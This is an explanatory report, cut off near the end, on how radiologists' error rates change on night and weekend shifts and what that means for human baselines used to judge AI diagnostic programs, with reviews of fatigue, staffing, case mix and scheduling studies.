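# Comparing AI errors with the errors of tired people on night and weekend shifts

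## What is a human baseline, and why would it change with the hour?

A human baseline is a measurement of how well people do a task, used to judge an artificial intelligence (AI) system. If radiologists find 85 of every 100 fractures in a set of X-rays and a program finds 90, the baseline is 85, and any claim that the program is "better than humans" depends on that number. The baseline depends on which people took the test and what state they were in. It could change with the hour because hospitals and airlines work through the night, when many of their staff are tired.

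*Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019) describes an experiment by Hanna and colleagues in which twelve radiologists, seven of them still in training, read bone X-rays once during the day and once in the morning after an overnight shift. Their diagnostic accuracy was 0.926 by day and 0.806 after the overnight shift, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A program that scored 0.87 on the same X-rays would be more accurate than these radiologists after a night's work but less accurate than they were by day.

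The experiment was small and artificial. Aquino, Shah and Kaplan (2025) note in *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* that each session had only 20 X-rays, 15 of them with a fracture, and that both sessions came at the end of a nine-hour shift, so the daytime readers were not fresh either. The proportion of fractures in each session was higher than any hospital sees. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton warn that radiologists' behaviour on test sets with so many abnormal cases does not reliably predict their behaviour in practice. The recorded gap between day and night is much smaller in routine work.

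### What the baseline measures

A single accuracy score combines two abilities, and fatigue may reduce one but not the other. Sensitivity is the share of real problems that a reader finds, so a reader who finds 90 of 100 fractures has a sensitivity of 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that a reader correctly clears, so a reader who raises a false alarm on 50 of 1,000 unbroken wrists has a specificity of 95%.

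An error profile includes more than an average error rate. It describes how often a decision-maker errs, in what ways, on which cases, how severely, and whether the errors cluster. Two readers may have the same error rate but different profiles. For example, each may get five cases in a hundred wrong, but one misses hairline cracks throughout the week while the other misses obvious breaks between four and six in the morning.

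Case mix is the kinds and severity of cases that arrive in a given period, such as sprained ankles on a Tuesday afternoon and car-crash victims on a Saturday night. It is the most common source of confounding, which is a difference in results caused by something other than what is being studied. Suppose a reader misses 2% of easy cases and 10% of hard ones, at both noon and 4 a.m. If a fifth of daytime cases and half of night cases are hard, the reader misses 3.6% by day and 6% at night. The miss rate rises by two-thirds even though the reader's skill hasn't changed. An AI program on the night shift would get the same hard cases, so its miss rate would probably rise too.

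### Six things that change overnight

Three of the causes act through fatigue: the body clock, how long a person has been awake, and time on task. Workload, staffing and case mix would change the error rate even if workers never got tired.

The body clock is a cluster of cells in the hypothalamus that responds to light and sets a daily rhythm of alertness. Tewari, Soliz and colleagues (2011), in *Does our sleep debt affect patients' safety?*, put the natural peaks of sleepiness between 3 and 7 a.m. and between 1 and 4 p.m., with people most alert around mid-morning and from 9 to 11 p.m. Sources differ by an hour or so on when alertness is lowest, but the term "circadian low" usually refers to roughly 2 to 6 a.m. Daylight makes it hard for night workers to sleep when they get home, so they start the next night short of rest.

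How long someone has been awake is separate from the time of day. A baker who slept until 3 a.m. is in the circadian low at 4 a.m. but has been awake for only an hour. A surgeon who got up at 5 a.m. and is still operating at 11 p.m. has been awake for 18 hours but has not yet reached the circadian low. Lost sleep also accumulates over days as sleep debt.

Time on task is how long a person has been working without a real break. Researchers began studying it after noticing that radar operators detected fewer ships and aircraft the longer they watched the screen, a decline that psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Participants in *The Impairing Effect of Mental Fatigue on Visual Sustained Attention* tracked a moving ball while responding to random signals, and their accuracy on the signals fell from 92.4% in the first 25 minutes to 87.35% in the last part of the hour.

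Professionals may not follow that pattern. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues looked for it in a randomised trial of English breast screening, with data from more than a million women. Two people read each mammogram, in batches of about 35. In half of the pairs, both readers took the batch in the same order, so if their attention lapsed late in the batch, it would affect the same films. In the other half, one reader worked backwards. If attention declined, these pairs should have caught more cancers, but they did not (odds ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.06). Readers also recalled fewer women for further tests as the batch went on, which suggests that a larger share of those recalled had cancer. This is good evidence against a decline within a short batch, but it doesn't show what happens in the tenth hour of a shift.

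The other causes come from how institutions organise off-hours work, meaning work in the evening, at night, at weekends and on holidays. Aquino and colleagues list a higher share of urgent scans and fewer staff to read them. In the surveys they cite, 38% to 43% of institutions left the first reading of children's scans to trainees alone for at least part of the off-hours. A heavy workload immediately cuts the time available for each case and also tires people as the shift goes on, so workload and fatigue are not fully separate causes.

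Which doctor is on duty can matter more than how tired that doctor is. Tewari and colleagues discuss a New York study in which patients had more complications when their usual junior doctor was off duty and a colleague covered. They suggest that a tired doctor who knows the patient may give better care than a rested one who does not.

### How researchers made fatigue measurable

Tiredness is hard to measure, and regulators who want to limit it need something to compare it with. In a 1997 paper in *Nature*, Dawson and Reid compared the effect of staying awake with the effect of alcohol. Tewari and colleagues report that people in the study who had been awake for 17 hours did about as badly on tests of psychomotor skill (coordinating perception and movement) as they did with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.05%. After 24 hours the equivalent was 0.10%, a level at which most American states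 at the time considered a driver intoxicated.

Other researchers got similar results. In an experiment described in the editorial *Fatigue*, people who had woken at about 6 a.m. performed as badly after 17 to 19 hours awake as they did at 0.05% blood alcohol, or worse. In *Fatigue-related impairment in the speed, accuracy and variability of psychomotor performance*, Maruff, Falleti and colleagues (2005) examined three papers that compared fatigue with alcohol. They accepted the idea of expressing fatigue as an alcohol equivalent but judged the statistical method in all three papers to be flawed.

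The 24-hour figure is also hard to interpret because it combines the effects of hours awake and the body clock. Somebody who gets up at six in the morning and stays up reaches 17 hours awake at eleven at night, well before the circadian low, and 24 hours at six the next morning, at the end of it.

The standard instrument for this kind of work is the psychomotor vigilance test. *Classifying attentional vulnerability to total sleep deprivation using baseline features* describes a ten-minute version in which a counter appears on a screen at random intervals of one to nine seconds, and the participant presses a button as fast as possible each time. Any response slower than half a second counts as a lapse. The test needs no expertise and has little to learn, so a bad score reflects attention more than skill. In *Machine Learning Models for the Classification of Sleep Deprivation Induced Performance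 Impairment*, participants' scores worsened slightly after 13 hours awake and more sharply after 17, and kept worsening until the experiment ended at 25 hours.

Bermudez, Klerman and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction of Vigilant Attention and Cognitive Performance Using Self-Reported Alertness, Circadian Phase*, analyzed results of the test from an experiment that separates the causes. Seventeen healthy young adults lived for about three weeks in dim rooms without clocks or any other sign of the time, on a schedule of "days" 42.85 hours long. The body clock cannot adjust to days that long and keeps running at about 24.2 hours, so over the weeks participants took the test at many combinations of body-clock time and hours awake. Eight of them had the usual proportion of time for sleep, and the other nine had the equivalent of 5.6 hours in every 24.

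| Average reaction time | Biological day, 2–10 hours awake | Biological night, 20–28 hours awake |
|---|---|---|
| Usual sleep | 306 ms | 571 ms |
| Restricted sleep | 297 ms | 2,614 ms |

The sleep-deprived participants were as quick as the others at their best hours, but at their worst they took more than two and a half seconds to press a button. Individual results varied greatly. An evaluator who tested both groups at ten in the morning, soon after they got up, could easily have concluded that they were equally fit for work.

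Bermudez and colleagues found that participants' ratings of their own alertness were the best single predictor of their performance, but still a weak one. One possible reason, from earlier studies they cite, is that when people keep sleeping too little, their ratings level off within a few days while their performance keeps falling for weeks.

The laboratory work shows that fatigue has a large effect on simple tasks, but it tests only attention. Reading a scan or deciding a case also takes knowledge and judgement, and Taylor-Phillips and Stinton found very little research that connects scores on any fatigue measure with the errors radiologists make. Studies of doctors are needed to estimate how many extra fractures a tired doctor misses.

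### Accidents on the night shift

Outside the laboratory, the most quoted figure is that night work carries about 1.3 times the accident risk of day work. *Modeling the Impact of the Components of Long Work Hours on Injuries* (Folkard and Lombardi, 2006) arrived at this figure by pooling five studies with some 12,500 injuries and accidents. Compared with the morning shift, the risk was 15.2% higher in the afternoon and 27.9% higher at night. It also rose over successive night shifts, and by the fourth night was about 36% higher than on the first. The workplaces were coal mines, a metal plant, a paint factory and engineering works.

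Hospital staff do not fit the figure neatly. Folkard and Lombardi cite injury rates among hospital employees in Oregon that were 1.81 times the day rate in the evening and 1.59 times at night, and they doubt that the work was equally risky on each shift. (Aquino and colleagues give 1.81 as the figure for hospital nights, but it belongs to the evening.)

*Characteristics of working hours and the risk of occupational injuries* (Härmä, Koskinen and colleagues, 2020) compared injured Finnish hospital employees with themselves on the same weekday one to four weeks earlier, which removes lasting differences between people. The odds of injury were no higher on night shifts (0.98) but were a third higher on the workday after one. *Permanent night work and risk of injuries* (Nabe-Nielsen, Aagaard and colleagues, 2026) followed 192,711 Danish hospital employees and found that people who worked only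 nights had about the same injury risk as people who worked only days. Those who rotated through day, evening and night shifts had a 37% higher risk than the permanent night workers. Adaptation may explain part of that, and so may selection, since people who cannot stand nights tend to stop working them.

An accident rate is a poor measure of how often people make wrong decisions. Most mistakes injure nobody, and an injury requires a nearby hazard as well as a mistake. The count also depends on who reports injuries. Folkard and Lombardi describe an engineering company that recorded far fewer injuries at night than by day. A nurse treated the mostly male workforce in the company clinic by day, but security guards at the gatehouse gave first aid when the clinic shut at night, which probably put many men off reporting minor injuries. Factories may also schedule their longer and safer production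 runs at night, and in American plants with permanent shifts the newest employees often start on nights. Folkard and Lombardi chose five studies that seemed to have dealt with such problems, and they think the incidents probably reflect mistakes and omissions fairly directly. The pooled figure is reasonable evidence that people in those industries make more mistakes at night, but it doesn't justify multiplying a radiologist's daytime miss rate by 1.3.

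### Size and cause

Claiming that a machine outperforms people at a particular hour requires knowing how much human performance changes at that hour and why. The size of the change determines whether it can reverse the comparison. A program that beats the daytime baseline by a wide margin will beat the night one too, and the hour matters only when the program and people perform about equally well.

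The cause determines how much of the problem a machine would share. A program does not get sleepy, but it would still face any harder cases that arrive at those hours, and a hospital can fix thin staffing by hiring. It is easy to confuse whether outcomes are worse at certain hours with why they are worse. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton recall that a higher death rate among patients admitted at weekends became an argument for seven-day working in British hospitals. But those patients were more severely ill, and the researchers behind the figures had called it "rash and misleading" to assume that the extra deaths were avoidable.

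## Do doctors make more errors at night?

The best evidence comes from radiology, because a second radiologist often checks the first one's reading, and researchers can study thousands of these real decisions, each with a time stamp. A hospital may let a junior radiologist report on an emergency scan at 3 a.m. so that treatment can start, then have a senior radiologist review it in the morning. The discrepancy rate is the share of first readings that the later reader changes. Researchers use it as a stand-in for the error rate, but it is imperfect because the second reader is sometimes the one who is wrong, and a tumour that both readers miss isn't counted.

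### The Mayo Clinic study

Earlier research on overnight errors had mostly looked at residents, doctors still in general radiology training. In *Radiologists make more errors interpreting off-hours body CT studies during overnight assignments*, Patel, Pizzitola and colleagues (2020) instead studied 32 fellows, who had finished residency and were training further in one specialty. The fellows worked alone outside regular hours and read 10,090 computed tomography (CT) scans, which are cross-sectional pictures built from X-rays, of the abdomen or pelvis between July 2014 and June 2018. An attending radiologist, the senior grade in an American hospital, reviewed each reading within ten hours. A change to the fellow's reading counted as an error only if it affected the patient's immediate or follow-up care.

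The fellows made errors on 44 of 2,195 scans during the day (2.0%) and on 240 of 7,895 at night (3.0%). That is about one extra error per hundred scans, or about 50% more. Twenty-two of the 32 fellows had a higher error rate at night, so a few weak readers do not account for the result. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 44 daytime errors. A simple calculation from the counts, treating every scan as independent, gives a night rate between 1.1 and 2.1 times the day rate.

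"Error" is a broad term here and includes missed findings that harm nobody. Yee (2020), in *CT interpretation errors more common after hours*, describes a 66-year-old woman with abdominal pain whose scan a radiologist read at 12:30 a.m. The radiologist found gallstones, and the emergency department sent her home with a matching diagnosis. At 6:30 a.m. an attending noticed that the lining of her womb was abnormally thick. The hospital called her back, and after six weeks of appointments a surgeon removed a benign polyp. She came to no harm, but the finding did need follow-up.

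Fischer (2020) reports that twelve of the fellows were training in breast imaging, eight in imaging of bones and joints, and twelve in magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) of the body, while the attendings who checked their work specialized in body imaging. Most of the fellows were therefore reading scans outside their chosen field, which probably raised their error rate at every hour. All the scans came from off-hours work, so "day" means 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekends and holidays only. If radiologists do worse on a Saturday morning than on a Tuesday morning, the study understates the gap between night and normal working hours.

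The fellows had at least 11 hours free before each assignment and worked no more than five assignments in a row before a break of at least 48 hours, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *The Off-Hours Effect in Radiology* (2020). They also had less work per hour at night. Overwork is therefore an unlikely explanation for their extra errors at night, although 11 free hours in daylight do not guarantee much sleep.

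| Time of reading | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 7 a.m. to noon | 1.1% |
| Noon to 6 p.m. | 2.6% |
| 6 p.m. to midnight | 2.5% |
| Midnight to 7 a.m. | 3.7% |

The evening readings were no worse than the afternoon ones. The hours after midnight raise the night average, and the morning hours lower the day average. The error rate rose from the first half to the second half of both day and night assignments, but only the rise at night was statistically significant. Some of the apparent effect of night may therefore come from having worked for six hours. Patient Safety Solutions suggests more ordinary causes as well, such as radiologists hurrying to clear their list before the shift ends or thinking about going home.

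In an editorial that Yee quotes, the radiologist Michael Bruno wrote that the study refutes the "wrongheaded assumption" that only trainees do worse after hours. That slightly overstates the result, since most of these fellows were not specialists in the scans they were reading. But the study does show that radiologists who have finished residency can also do worse after hours.

### Millions of scans read at a distance

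Teleradiology companies employ radiologists to read scans remotely for hospitals, and their records are far larger than any one hospital's. In *Daytime, evening, and overnight*, Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2023) used 5,883,980 scans that an American company handled between 2012 and 2016. For each scan, one of the company's radiologists with fellowship training in the relevant specialty wrote a preliminary report, and the client hospital then wrote the final one.

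In the study by Aquino and colleagues, the rate of major discrepancies for common scans (X-rays, ultrasound and ordinary CT) was 0.13% during the day and evening and 0.14% overnight. For advanced scans (MRI and CT angiography, which shows the blood vessels), it was 0.15% by day, 0.20% in the evening and 0.23% overnight.

In proportion, the increase for advanced scans is the same as in Patel's study, about half as many again. In absolute terms it amounts to eight more major discrepancies in every 10,000 scans. For common scans there is about one more in 10,000, a difference that only a very large sample could detect. (Zhou and colleagues also publish a relative risk of 0.57 for common scans by day against overnight, which is hard to reconcile with those rates, since 0.13 divided by 0.14 is about 0.93. For advanced scans the published ratio and the rates agree.)

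Differences between night and day cases could explain some of the rise. A doctor who orders an MRI at 3 a.m. usually has a reason not to wait until morning, so overnight scans may include more strokes and spinal emergencies and fewer routine check-ups. Zhou and colleagues advise hospitals to keep advanced scans for the daytime where they can. If a hospital followed this advice, its remaining overnight scans would be even harder on average, and its overnight discrepancy rate could go up even as its patients got better care.

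In *Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy* (2018), Hanna, Lamoureux and colleagues studied shift length using a teleradiology practice's 2015 records, rather than an experiment like Hanna's with bone X-rays. They found 4,294 major discrepancies among 2,922,377 scans (0.15%). These came on average nine hours into the shift and peaked between the tenth and twelfth hours. Shifts with a major discrepancy averaged 119 scans, compared with 68 for all shifts, and Hanna and colleagues conclude that higher volume goes with more errors.

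The comparison of volumes is weak evidence that workload affects accuracy. A busy shift offers more chances for an error, so shifts with an error would be busier than average even if every scan carried the same risk. With a constant risk per scan, the expected volume of a shift that contains an error is the mean plus the variance divided by the mean. Using the published mean (67.6 scans) and standard deviation (60.24), that is 67.6 + 60.24²/67.6, or about 121 scans. The observed figure was 119, which is about what one would expect if workload had no effect on accuracy.

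A peak in errors in the eleventh hour doesn't necessarily mean a higher error rate, because radiologists may also read more scans then. A smaller study by Ruutiainen and colleagues, described by Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, avoids this problem by comparing rates per scan. Ten residents read 8,062 scans while working for more than ten hours at a stretch, and major discrepancies affected 2% of their reports in the last two hours and 1% before that. Novell Teixido, Malet-Munte and colleagues (2011) studied even longer duties in *The Longer the Call, the Harder the Fall*. They found that 13.6% of abdominal CT reports written after the seventeenth hour on call needed an important addition, significantly more than earlier in the duty. But only 66 reports were written that late, so the percentage represents nine patients.

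### Errors at the weekend

The term "off-hours" usually covers both nights and weekends, but a radiologist working on a Sunday afternoon is nowhere near the circadian low. Ivanovic and colleagues looked at weekends separately in a study of neuroradiologists, who read scans of the brain and spine, at a large academic hospital. They compared 564 scans with a diagnostic error to 1,019 without one, matched in pairs or trios by radiologist and type of scan. Weekend readings made up 20.4% of the scans with errors and 13.8% of the others, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Assesses Contributing Factors to Diagnostic Errors in Neuroradiology*.

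The odds ratio for an error at the weekend was 1.69, after adjustment for workload, time spent on each scan, the presence of a trainee and whether the patient came from the emergency department or the wards. When errors are rare, an odds ratio is close to a ratio of error rates, so a neuroradiologist at this hospital was roughly 70% more likely to make an error on a given scan at the weekend. Weaker staff on weekend duty cannot be the reason, because the matching compared radiologists with themselves.

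The same study gives better evidence on workload than the teleradiology records do, because it sampled scans instead of shifts. Scans with errors came from shifts averaging 50.0 scans, and scans without errors came from shifts averaging 45.4. This modest difference remained after adjustment. Errors were also associated with slightly longer reading times (16.3 minutes against 14.8), probably because hard cases take longer. On weekends, neither workload nor reading time was clearly linked to errors, possibly because there were fewer scans to analyse. Ivanovic and colleagues suspect, however, that errors really do arise differently on weekends.

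The study does not establish the cause. Weekend patients may have had less obvious problems or less detailed medical records, and the radiologists may have had fewer colleagues to ask. The higher death rate among patients admitted at weekends is a separate matter because it depends on many things besides how scans are read.

### Why one study finds twenty times as many errors as another

Patel and colleagues found errors on 3% of night scans, while the teleradiology company recorded major discrepancies on about 0.14%. This difference doesn't mean the company's radiologists were twenty times better.

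The biggest reason is that researchers looked harder for errors in some studies than in others. *Diurnal variation of major error rates* (Kliewer, Mao and colleagues, 2020) covers the same kind of scan as Patel, CT of the abdomen and pelvis, at the University of Wisconsin. Over ten years the department read some 440,000 of these scans and recorded 252 major errors, a rate of about 0.06%, or one-fiftieth of Patel's night rate. The department did not recheck every scan for errors, so an error entered the database only if somebody happened to discover it, for example because a later scan showed that a tumour had been there all along. The error also had to have potentially harmful consequences for treatment and be one that an ordinary general radiologist would not have made. Kliewer and colleagues accept that the database probably missed many errors.

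The same set of scans can yield very different error rates, depending on how serious a disagreement must be to count as an error. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, consultants reviewed 993 urgent CT and MRI scans that residents had reported overnight. They disagreed with 14.5% of the reports, but the disagreement would have altered treatment in only 5.6% and was major in 1.8%.

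An error rate also depends on which cases are counted. The Radiological Society of North America's *Human Factors Drive Radiology Error Rates* reports that the radiologist Leo Henry Garland found in 1949 that experienced colleagues missed important findings on about 30% of chest X-rays that showed disease. If only one film in ten were abnormal, the same readers would have missed something on 3% of all films.

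Error rates also vary with the body part scanned. AuntMinnie's *Residents do well in overnight reads, but miss a few* describes a study of more than 6,000 CT readings by residents on overnight duty. The residents made errors on fewer than 2% of head scans but on up to 5% of adult abdominal scans.

Finally, the error rate depends on who reads the scan. For *On-call or not on-call, what difference does it make in paediatric radiology?* (Klein, Offiah and colleagues, 2025), specialists in children's radiology at seven European hospitals reviewed 464 on-call examinations from nights, weekends and holidays. They disagreed with 17.4% of the reports by residents and 36.6% of those by general radiologists, but with none of the 59 reports by fellow specialists. The comparison favours the specialists, because the reviewers could see who had written each report and may have found it easier to agree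 with colleagues who had the same training. The study also had no daytime group for comparison. But the gap between kinds of reader is much wider than any gap between hours, so a hospital could easily mistake the effect of having no children's radiologists at night for the effect of tiredness.

An error rate from one study therefore can't serve as the human baseline for an AI system tested in another. A program that disagrees with a senior radiologist on 1% of scans looks excellent compared with Patel's fellows but terrible compared with the teleradiology company. Only a comparison of day and night within the same study, using the same definition of error, can show how the hour affects errors.

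### Studies that found no increase

In *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs*, Huhtanen, Nyman and colleagues (2023) collected 1,006 reports on X-rays of injured limbs and pelvises in Finland. Two specialists who had not seen the reports read all the X-rays again. The original readers had missed 67 findings and reported 32 that were not there. The team found no statistically significant difference between morning, evening and night shifts, although they had expected more missed findings in the evening and at night.

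The detailed figures are less reassuring. They appear in *Correction* (2024), which the team published after discovering that its software had swapped sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity was 0.89 between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. and 0.84 at other times, so readers missed 11 of every 100 real findings in the first period and 16 in the second, an increase of nearly half. Specificity hardly changed (0.92 and 0.91). The margins of error on the two sensitivities overlap, and with only about 400 abnormal X-rays, the study was too small to distinguish a difference of this size from chance. The results are compatible with no effect or with one as large as Patel's.

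Staffing could also explain part of the Finnish difference. Residents wrote about a third of the daytime reports and three-fifths of the evening and night ones. Their sensitivity fell from 0.91 during the day to 0.83 in the evening and at night, while the specialists' fell from 0.89 to 0.85. Both groups did somewhat worse, so the change in staff does not explain all of the difference, if the difference is real.

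By contrast, *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found no increase in errors at night among 14 junior radiologists at a Shanghai hospital. Across 8,338 emergency reports, senior radiologists made a clinically meaningful correction to 25.09% of the daytime reports and 21.91% of the night ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ten of the 14 juniors needed fewer corrections at night. Within each shift, the correction rate fell as the hours went by, the reverse of what Patel found.

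| Time of reading | Reports per hour | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 11 a.m. | 30.3 | 28.9% |
| 11 a.m. to 4 p.m. | 23.6 | 22.2% |
| 8 p.m. to 2 a.m. | 30.1 | 22.9% |
| 2 to 8 a.m. | 10.3 | 19.1% |

Wu and colleagues attribute the low rate after 2 a.m. largely to the lighter load, since the juniors then had about six minutes for each report, compared with two minutes at the start of either shift. Load cannot be the only cause, because between 8 p.m. and 2 a.m. the juniors worked as fast as they did first thing in the morning and still needed fewer corrections. Rest may have helped, since the hospital gave radiologists at least 24 hours off before a night shift but no special rest before a day shift.

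Correction rates may also understate errors at night if the reviewers are tired. The senior radiologists in Shanghai worked the same shift as the juniors whose scans they checked. If a senior doctor is also tired at 5 a.m. and misses mistakes, the correction rate could fall even as the number of mistakes rises. This is less of a problem in Patel's study, because the attendings reviewed the night's scans up to ten hours later.

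The Shanghai figures also show that an average is a poor guide to an individual. At night the seniors corrected 3.6% of one junior's reports and 50.2% of another's. No study has found a difference between day and night nearly that large.

Another result that does not fit comes from peer learning, in which radiologists flag cases a colleague could learn from, usually because of a mistake. Aquino and colleagues cite an analysis by Sammer and colleagues of reports by children's radiologists. The rate of flagged cases was highest for reports from 5 p.m. to 10 p.m. and lowest for those from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., even though each radiologist handled the most scans per hour overnight. These were trained specialists, and people who choose regular night work may tolerate it well. Flagging also depends on a colleague taking the trouble, and overnight cases may have attracted less attention, so I would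 not read the figures as error rates.

Studies disagree on whether a quiet night helps. In Shanghai, a light workload went with fewer corrections. *Reporting Discrepancy Resolved by Findings and Time*, a study of 2,947 ankle X-rays from an emergency department, found more disagreements outside working hours, though the rise in major ones after midnight fell just short of statistical significance. Its proposed explanation is that doctors had too little to do.

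Long sessions do not seem to worsen readers' performance in breast screening. The English trial found no decline within a short batch, and *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* reports a similar result for much longer runs, based on data from 1,069,566 women and 360 readers. The share of cancers that readers found stayed level even when they read as many as 200 women's mammograms without a 20-minute break. The time of day also made little difference. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton describe an analysis of part of the English trial in which women were 1.07 times as likely to be recalled for more tests if their mammograms were read between 5 p.m. and about 1 a.m., but the number of cancers found did not change significantly. However, screening is planned work, and its readers are not handling emergencies at the end of a 13-hour night.

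### Daytime is uneven too

Doctors' accuracy can also vary during the day, so daytime is not always a steady baseline for judging night work. Alshabibi, Suleiman and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of time of day on radiology image interpretations*, analysed the results of 197 radiologists who had read test sets of mammograms at workshops. Their specificity was 82.74% between 8 and 10 a.m. and 71.70% between 10 a.m. and noon, which means that false alarms rose from about 17 to 28 per 100 healthy cases. Specificity recovered to 81.39% in the mid-afternoon and dropped again to 73.95% after 4 p.m.

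The radiologists' ability to find cancers did not vary significantly with the time of day, nor did a combined score of overall accuracy. They may have become more willing to call something suspicious without becoming worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue. A third of the test cases were malignant, so the 11-point fall, like other results from test sets, may not carry over to a clinic.

Real screening shows a similar pattern among less experienced radiologists. In a study of more than 97,000 mammograms by Bernstein and colleagues, reported in The Hospitalist (2022), these radiologists recalled more women and raised more false alarms the longer they had been working that day.

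Kliewer and colleagues found a comparable daily pattern for serious errors on abdominal CT, most of which were missed findings. The error rate rose through the morning until noon, fell during the afternoon and rose again after 4 p.m. It was highest on Mondays. The recorded rate at weekends was half that on weekdays, but they left nights and weekends out of their main analysis. During those shifts there were fewer scans, residents read them first and specialists checked them later in batches, so the two sets of figures did not measure the same thing.

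If late morning is a bad time, a study that takes its daytime readings from 8 to 10 a.m. will find a larger night effect than one that takes them from 11 to noon. With Patel's figures, the night rate would be nearly three times the day rate if the baseline were the morning (1.1%), but only slightly above it if the baseline were the afternoon (2.6%).

### Do better schedules remove the gap?

If tiredness causes the extra errors, shorter shifts should prevent some of them. Two randomised trials in intensive care tested this and found opposite results. Both measured errors far more closely than hospitals normally do, but neither concerned radiology or compared night with day.

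*Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors in Intensive Care Units* (Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues, 2004) compared two schedules for interns, who are doctors in their first year after medical school. On the traditional schedule, every other shift lasted 24 hours or more. The new schedule eliminated those shifts and reduced weekly hours. Observers followed the interns at work, and two doctors who did not know which schedule applied rated each incident. Interns made 36% more serious errors on the traditional schedule than on the new one (136.0 versus 100.1 per 1,000 patient-days). They also made more serious diagnostic errors on the traditional schedule (18.6 versus 3.3 per 1,000 patient-days).

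Sixteen years later, Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues (2020) tested shorter shifts again with residents in six children's intensive care units, in *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts*. This time the residents made more serious errors when working shifts of 16 hours or less (97.1 per 1,000 patient-days) than when working shifts of 24 hours or more (79.0).

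Workload probably explains why residents made more errors on the shorter shifts. They looked after 8.8 patients each on average, compared with 6.7 on the longer shifts, and after adjustment for this difference the shorter shifts were no longer associated with more errors. With shorter shifts, errors fell in one unit, stayed about the same in two and rose in three. The adjustment is weaker evidence than the main result because the trial randomly assigned schedules but not workloads. But it fits a practical problem that any hospital would face. Shorter shifts need more doctors to cover the same hours, so if a hospital does not hire them, its doctors will be less tired but overstretched.

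Generous rest between shifts did not close the gap for Patel's fellows either. They had the minimum of 11 hours between shifts that Aquino and colleagues cite from recommendations in other fields, but they worked up to five nights in a row and up to 13 hours a night, above the recommended limits of three nights and nine hours. Aquino and colleagues also recommend overlapping shifts so that people can take breaks, and they cite a study in which residents' accuracy declined over long hours and improved after a break.

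Double reading is designed to catch the first reader's mistakes rather than prevent them. The 240 night errors in Patel's study were all found this way, within hours. However, Patient Safety Solutions points out that both the patient and the emergency doctor may have left by the time the second reading arrives, and somebody has to make sure the correction reaches a person who can act on it. Senior radiologists on the night shift would give a final answer at once, but they would be working the same hours as the people they replaced.

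Radiologists can avoid night work by reading scans remotely from another time zone. Patient Safety Solutions describes a small rural American hospital that sent its overnight scans to radiologists in Israel, where it was already day. They held American licences, and the hospital's doctors could discuss scans with them by phone. This arrangement removes the body clock as a cause of errors without changing the patients or their injuries. Teleradiology alone does not do this, as the overnight rise in Zhou's data shows. Remote radiologists also cannot carry out examinations that need someone in the room.

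### How large is the effect, and how much of it is fatigue?

Three otherwise dissimilar studies found similar relative increases in errors. Errors were about 50% more frequent at night on Patel's abdominal scans and on the teleradiology company's advanced scans. In Finland, missed findings rose by nearly as much outside daytime hours, though that increase may be due to chance. The increase was under 10% on the company's common scans, and there was none in Shanghai or in the peer-learning data. The evidence suggests that radiologists usually do somewhat worse overnight, especially on difficult scans and in the second half of a long shift, and that a doubling of errors would be unusual. The absolute increase ranges from about one extra error in 10,000 scans to one in 100, mainly because the studies counted errors differently.

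The clearest evidence that fatigue itself contributes comes from experiments in which radiologists read test cases when fresh and when tired, which controls for the difficulty of the cases. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton describe a series by Krupinski and colleagues on the effects of an ordinary working day. Among 40 readers looking for fractures, accuracy fell from 0.885 before the day's work to 0.852 after it. In a search for nodules on chest CT, residents' scores fell from 79% to 75%, while attendings' scores did not fall. For major fractures on scans of badly injured patients, tired and fresh readers did equally well. These declines are much smaller than the fall of 0.12 after a night shift in Hanna's experiment, which suggests that a night's work reduces accuracy more than a day's, at least on test sets.

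Patel's counts give a rough estimate of fatigue's effect in real work. At their daytime error rate, the fellows would have made about 158 errors on the 7,895 night scans. They made 240, so about 82, or a third, were extra. Fatigue explains only part of that third, because harder cases and end-of-shift haste also contributed. Counting only the rise after midnight gives about 40 extra errors, or one in six. Both estimates would be too low if the fellows were already tired on their weekend day shifts, or if the night scans were easier than the day scans. If neither was true, a reader with the same skills who never got tired would still have made at least two-thirds of the errors on those nights.

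## Is hospital care worse at the weekend?

Patients admitted to hospital at the weekend are more likely to die than those admitted on a weekday. Researchers call this the weekend effect and have found it in many countries. It is the best-known evidence that hospitals do worse at certain times, but it is based on deaths, whereas the radiology studies counted mistakes. Weekend patients are also sicker on average, which explains much of the gap. There is little sign that hospital doctors make more errors with them overall, although care seems to be worse for some urgent conditions.

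The weekend effect is measured by the day of admission, not the day of death. A man who arrives on a Saturday and dies the following Thursday counts as a weekend case, even though weekday staff gave him most of his care.

### From an Ontario study to an English policy

Bell and Redelmeier (2001), in *Mortality among patients admitted to hospitals on weekends as compared with weekdays*, examined 3.8 million emergency admissions in Ontario between 1988 and 1997. They suspected that low weekend staffing was causing deaths. To test this, they compared three conditions in which the first hours are critical, such as a ruptured aorta, with three in which staffing on arrival should matter little. Patients with the critical conditions died more often if they were admitted at the weekend than on a weekday, but there was no such increase for the other three conditions.

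They also searched the 100 conditions that caused the most deaths, without predicting which would show a gap. Weekend patients had a significantly higher death rate for 23 of them and a significantly lower rate for none. Chance alone would produce about five significant differences in a hundred comparisons, and some of those would be lower death rates at the weekend. Marang-van de Mheen and Vincent point out in *Moving beyond the weekend effect* that most later researchers also looked for a gap first and speculated about its causes afterwards, which made the causes hard to identify.

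The effect became a political issue in England. NHS England, which oversees the National Health Service there, launched a seven-day services programme in 2013. Six of the programme's ten standards required consultants (senior specialists) or other senior doctors to deliver or direct emergency patients' care. Aldridge, Bion and colleagues (2016), in *Weekend specialist intensity and admission mortality in acute hospital trusts in England*, cite an estimated cost of £1.07 billion to £1.43 billion.

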